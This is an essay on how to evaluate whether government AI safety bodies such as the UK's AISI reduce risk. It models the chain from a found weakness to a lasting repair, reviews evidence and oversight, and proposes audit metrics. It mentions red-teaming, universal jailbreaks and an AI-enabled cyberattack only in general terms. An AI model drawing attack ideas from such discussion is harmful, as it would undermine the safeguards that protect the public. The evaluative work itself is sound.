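Fines and withdrawal from the European market work badly against a company that gives its model away and earns little in Europe. The European Commission could fine such a company, but might be unable to collect the money if the company had no European assets. Withdrawing the model from the European market would not protect Europe from attack either, since a gang elsewhere could still use it against a European hospital. The US government is best placed to prevent this for American models, and the Chinese government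 for Chinese ones. Other countries can test the models they can get, repair their own systems and negotiate.

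## Judging whether the work reduces risk

A safety body succeeds when something bad does not happen, which is hard to observe. Suppose the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 5 per cent a year and a safety body halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 78 per cent (0.975¹⁰), compared with 60 per cent if the body had no effect (0.95¹⁰). Someone who was 50 per cent sure at the start that the body works would be only 56 per cent sure after ten such years.

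Smaller harms happen more often, but it is still hard to know who limited them. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records what Burnham told MPs about the attack on the welfare ministry on 27 November. He said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", and that officials had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline. He knew of no evidence at that point that the attackers had taken personal data. AISI had run exercises with government teams the year before, but the public record does not support crediting it with limiting the damage or blaming it for failing to prevent the attack.

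Developers might also have acted without AISI. If AISI reports 40 weaknesses and the company's own testers would have found 30 of them before launch, AISI has added only ten. But a company that expects a government test may prepare more carefully, and a count of reported weaknesses would not include that benefit.

### From activity to outcome

An auditor should assess four things separately. Activity is what staff do, such as testing a model, and output is what they produce, such as a report or software. A changed decision is something someone else does differently because of that work, such as repairing a filter, delaying a release or making a rule. The outcome is less harm. A safety body controls its activity but has little control over the outcome, so it may be tempted to report mostly activity.

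Beaumont, AISI's director at the time, listed ten achievements for 2025. Most describe activities or outputs, including a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Two describe changes in what others did, with developers fixing weaknesses and outsiders adopting AISI's software. None of the ten is a measure of harm. Beaumont counted "dozens" of weaknesses from AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, but 62,000 from a joint exercise with the security company Grey Swan. These totals are so far apart that we would learn little about risk by adding them together.

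AISI's parent ministry, DSIT, had no better measure. Its one key indicator for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who had recently experienced potentially harmful content or behaviour online (66 per cent in mid-2025). AISI could help prevent an epidemic without changing that figure. None of DSIT's ten principal risks at the end of the year concerned the dangers of advanced AI either, so their not materialising is no evidence about AISI. DSIT did measure results elsewhere, reporting that an AI tool for analysing public consultations had saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours.

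### The chain from a weakness to a lasting repair

Suppose testers find a serious weakness with probability 0.8, report it in time with probability 0.7, and persuade the developer to fix it with probability 0.6. The fix lasts with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The probability that all four steps work is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent.

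| Link | Probability | Whole chain if this link improves by 10 points | Whole chain if this link never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | 0.8 | 18.9% | 21% |
| Report it in time | 0.7 | 19.2% | 24% |
| Get it fixed | 0.6 | 19.6% | 28% |
| Keep it fixed | 0.5 | 20.2% | 34% |

With these figures, perfect detection would improve the result by a quarter, while making every fix last would double it. Raising the share of fixes that last by ten points adds 1.6 times as much as raising detection by ten points. A safety body should therefore spend its next pound on retesting, unless each point gained there costs more than 1.6 times as much as a point in detection.

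Retesting is probably the better choice on the real figures too. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so its chance of finding that kind of weakness is already close to 1. AISI and the companies have not published how many repairs still worked six months later.

The estimate treats all weaknesses as equally harmful and leaves out partial repairs that make an attack slower. It also counts repairs that would have happened without the safety body. If the developer alone would have made lasting repairs to 10 per cent of the weaknesses, the body adds about 7 percentage points rather than 17. If attackers can switch to an open-weight model with no safeguards, even a lasting repair may prevent very little harm.

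### Evidence that decisions changed

The best evidence concerns repairs, and nearly all of it comes from the people involved. Speaking as a technology minister, Narayan told Parliament that developers had addressed "a large number" of weaknesses found by AISI before release, but he did not give the number (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a minister who told the House of Lords in June that AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The minister said the models "were used to identify risks in advance", but did not name a risk or describe any response to one.

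There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release mainly because of a government test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Transformer concluded that government tests had little influence on the US restrictions placed on Anthropic's models in June.

AISI's effect on what ministers say is easier to trace. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement from September 2026, Narayan cited AISI's estimate of how fast models' cyber ability was growing. He used it to explain why the government was responding to a series of incidents involving AI agents.

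It is harder to show that AISI changed policy. When Burnham announced new principles for AI safety on 30 November, he quoted AISI's letter to him. Byrne, who chairs a Commons committee, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a report from his committee had "set out many of the principles the PM picked up today". The letter and the report may both have shaped the principles, and Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies.

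The table gives the clearest public examples for each body.

| What changed | Safety body | Who reported it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse | AISI | OpenAI and AISI | None published |
| OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISSI | OpenAI and NIST | None published |
| Ministers and Ofcom warned businesses about Mythos Preview | AISI | The letters cite AISI | Anyone can read the letters |
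| Apollo Research and METR built on Inspect | AISI | AISI, quoting both users | The code is public |
| About two dozen companies signed the Code of Practice | EU AI Office | The Commission | Signatures are public, but compliance is harder to see |

AISI's toolkit, Inspect, has the best evidence of adoption. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect's code, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use the toolkit, including the American one. This shows that testers find the software useful, but not that it has made any model safer.

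The EU AI Office has the strongest powers but the least evidence of results, because it has only been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. A company's safety policy is weak evidence of the Code's effect, since California law also requires one and some companies had policies before the Code or the law existed. The companies' answers to the Office's first formal requests may eventually provide better evidence, if the Commission publishes what the companies changed.

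### Who has examined the institutes

Parliament has looked at AISI most closely. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and recognised the institute as an international centre of expertise. But the committee was mainly looking for gaps in British law, and did not measure how much risk AISI had removed. One of the ten gaps it identified is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. AISI's claims about repairs also lack independent verification.

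MPs also had trouble arranging to question AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained in a letter to AISI's director on 7 September that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), AISI gave evidence in public on 13 October, after former and current employees of AI companies. That order let MPs ask the companies how they worked with AISI before questioning the institute.

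Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which checks government spending, lists a financial audit of DSIT's accounts from July 2026 on its *Science and innovation* page. Such an audit can show where AISI's money went, but not whether the spending reduced risk. The NAO does not appear to have published a value-for-money study of AISI.

Outside praise often rests on official accounts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective", but they link to DSIT's annual report for the weaknesses AISI found and to AISI's own blog for the spread of its tools. Academic referees have checked some of AISI's research, including the persuasion study, which appeared in *Science*. They judge whether a study's methods support its findings, not whether the institute makes anyone safer. No academic study seems to have compared similar models with and without a government test.

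AISI's loss of access in autumn 2026 makes a small version of that comparison possible. An outside red team could attack both the models AISI had tested and the models companies had withheld, without knowing which were which. With so few models, the result would only be suggestive, but it would be better evidence than a company's description of its own fixes.

### The main criticisms

Critics worry that people may assume a tested model is safe. AISI does not encourage that assumption. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. But politicians describe the work more confidently. The phrase "used to identify risks in advance" could easily leave a listener thinking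 that the risks had also been removed. AISI could reduce this misunderstanding by giving ministers, with each result, one sentence on what the test did not cover and asking them to use it.

A body that depends on voluntary access may also hesitate to criticise the companies that grant it. AISI has still published embarrassing findings about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders cannot tell whether it softened or withheld others. The Commons committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with the government's safety assessment.

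Career moves between government and the companies add to the worry. The government let Matt Clifford remain chair of ARIA, a public research agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In September 2026, Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before allowing this. ARIA is separate from AISI, but AISI recruits people with the same expertise and could face the same conflict.

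The institutes are also much smaller than the companies. In 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the science committee, worried that regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command" (Computer Weekly). DSIT's research budget for the four years to March 2030 included £240 million for AISI, about 0.4 per cent of the total. A tester does not need to match a developer's budget, because breaking a safeguard costs far less than training a model. But a team that can break any one system may still be too small to test every important release, and retests are probably the easiest work to drop.

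Finally, evaluation tools could speed up the development of more capable models. Inspect has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, many for coding and agents, which a developer could use to find out where its next model needs to improve. Apollo Research said Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves", and a small AI developer could save as much time. Large developers already have their own tools, so the effect on the most capable models is probably slight. Advice on improving a model's performance is riskier to publish than software for keeping logs or isolating agents. AISI could reasonably publish the software and give the advice only to trusted testers.

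### What drug regulators could measure

Drug approval shows how a regulator can sometimes prove that it prevented harm. The sedative thalidomide was already on sale in Europe when a company applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for better safety evidence and did not approve the drug. Her early concerns included nerve damage. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects.

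Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, some from tablets the company had given doctors for trials. It had about four times as many births a year as West Germany, so if Americans had used the drug as widely, it would probably have harmed more than 10,000 American babies. Historians can credit the US refusal to approve the drug with preventing so much harm because West Germany served as a rough comparison group.

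AI safety bodies can rarely judge their work by comparing countries that allowed a model with countries that banned it. Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, and an attacker can use the model against a hospital in a country that banned it. A drug stays the same after approval, but developers update models and attackers look for new ways around safeguards. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who blocked thalidomide, could keep a drug off the market, whereas AISI and CAISI can only advise.

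A safety body could still choose at random which safeguards receive extra testing when it cannot test them all, as drug researchers do when deciding which patients receive a treatment. If an independent team later needed twice as long to break those safeguards as the others, that would be good evidence that the extra testing helped. The body should always test the most dangerous weaknesses, because leaving them untested would put people at risk.

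### What an auditor could collect each year

An auditor with security clearance could collect the figures below without publishing details that would help attackers. AISI should agree on definitions beforehand, because it could otherwise raise its score by counting one weakness as five.

- **Lasting repairs.** The number of serious weaknesses reported, and the shares that developers fixed before release and that still resisted attack six months later.
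- **Speed.** The median number of days from finding a weakness to reporting it, and from the report to the repair.
- **Strength of safeguards.** The hours and computing money needed to break a safeguard before and after repairs, as measured by a team that did not help to make them.
- **Coverage.** The share of major releases that the body tested, and how many days it had for each.
- **Changed decisions.** Cases in which a developer or minister wrote down a plan before seeing the result and then changed it. This would be much stronger evidence than a later statement that the advice was useful.
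- **Missed dangers.** Real incidents involving abilities or behaviour that earlier tests had failed to detect.
- **Unwelcome findings.** The number of critical results that the body published, delayed or withheld, with the reasons for each.
- **Harm from testing.** Every incident the body caused. The entry for 2026 would include the July incident that AISI reported.
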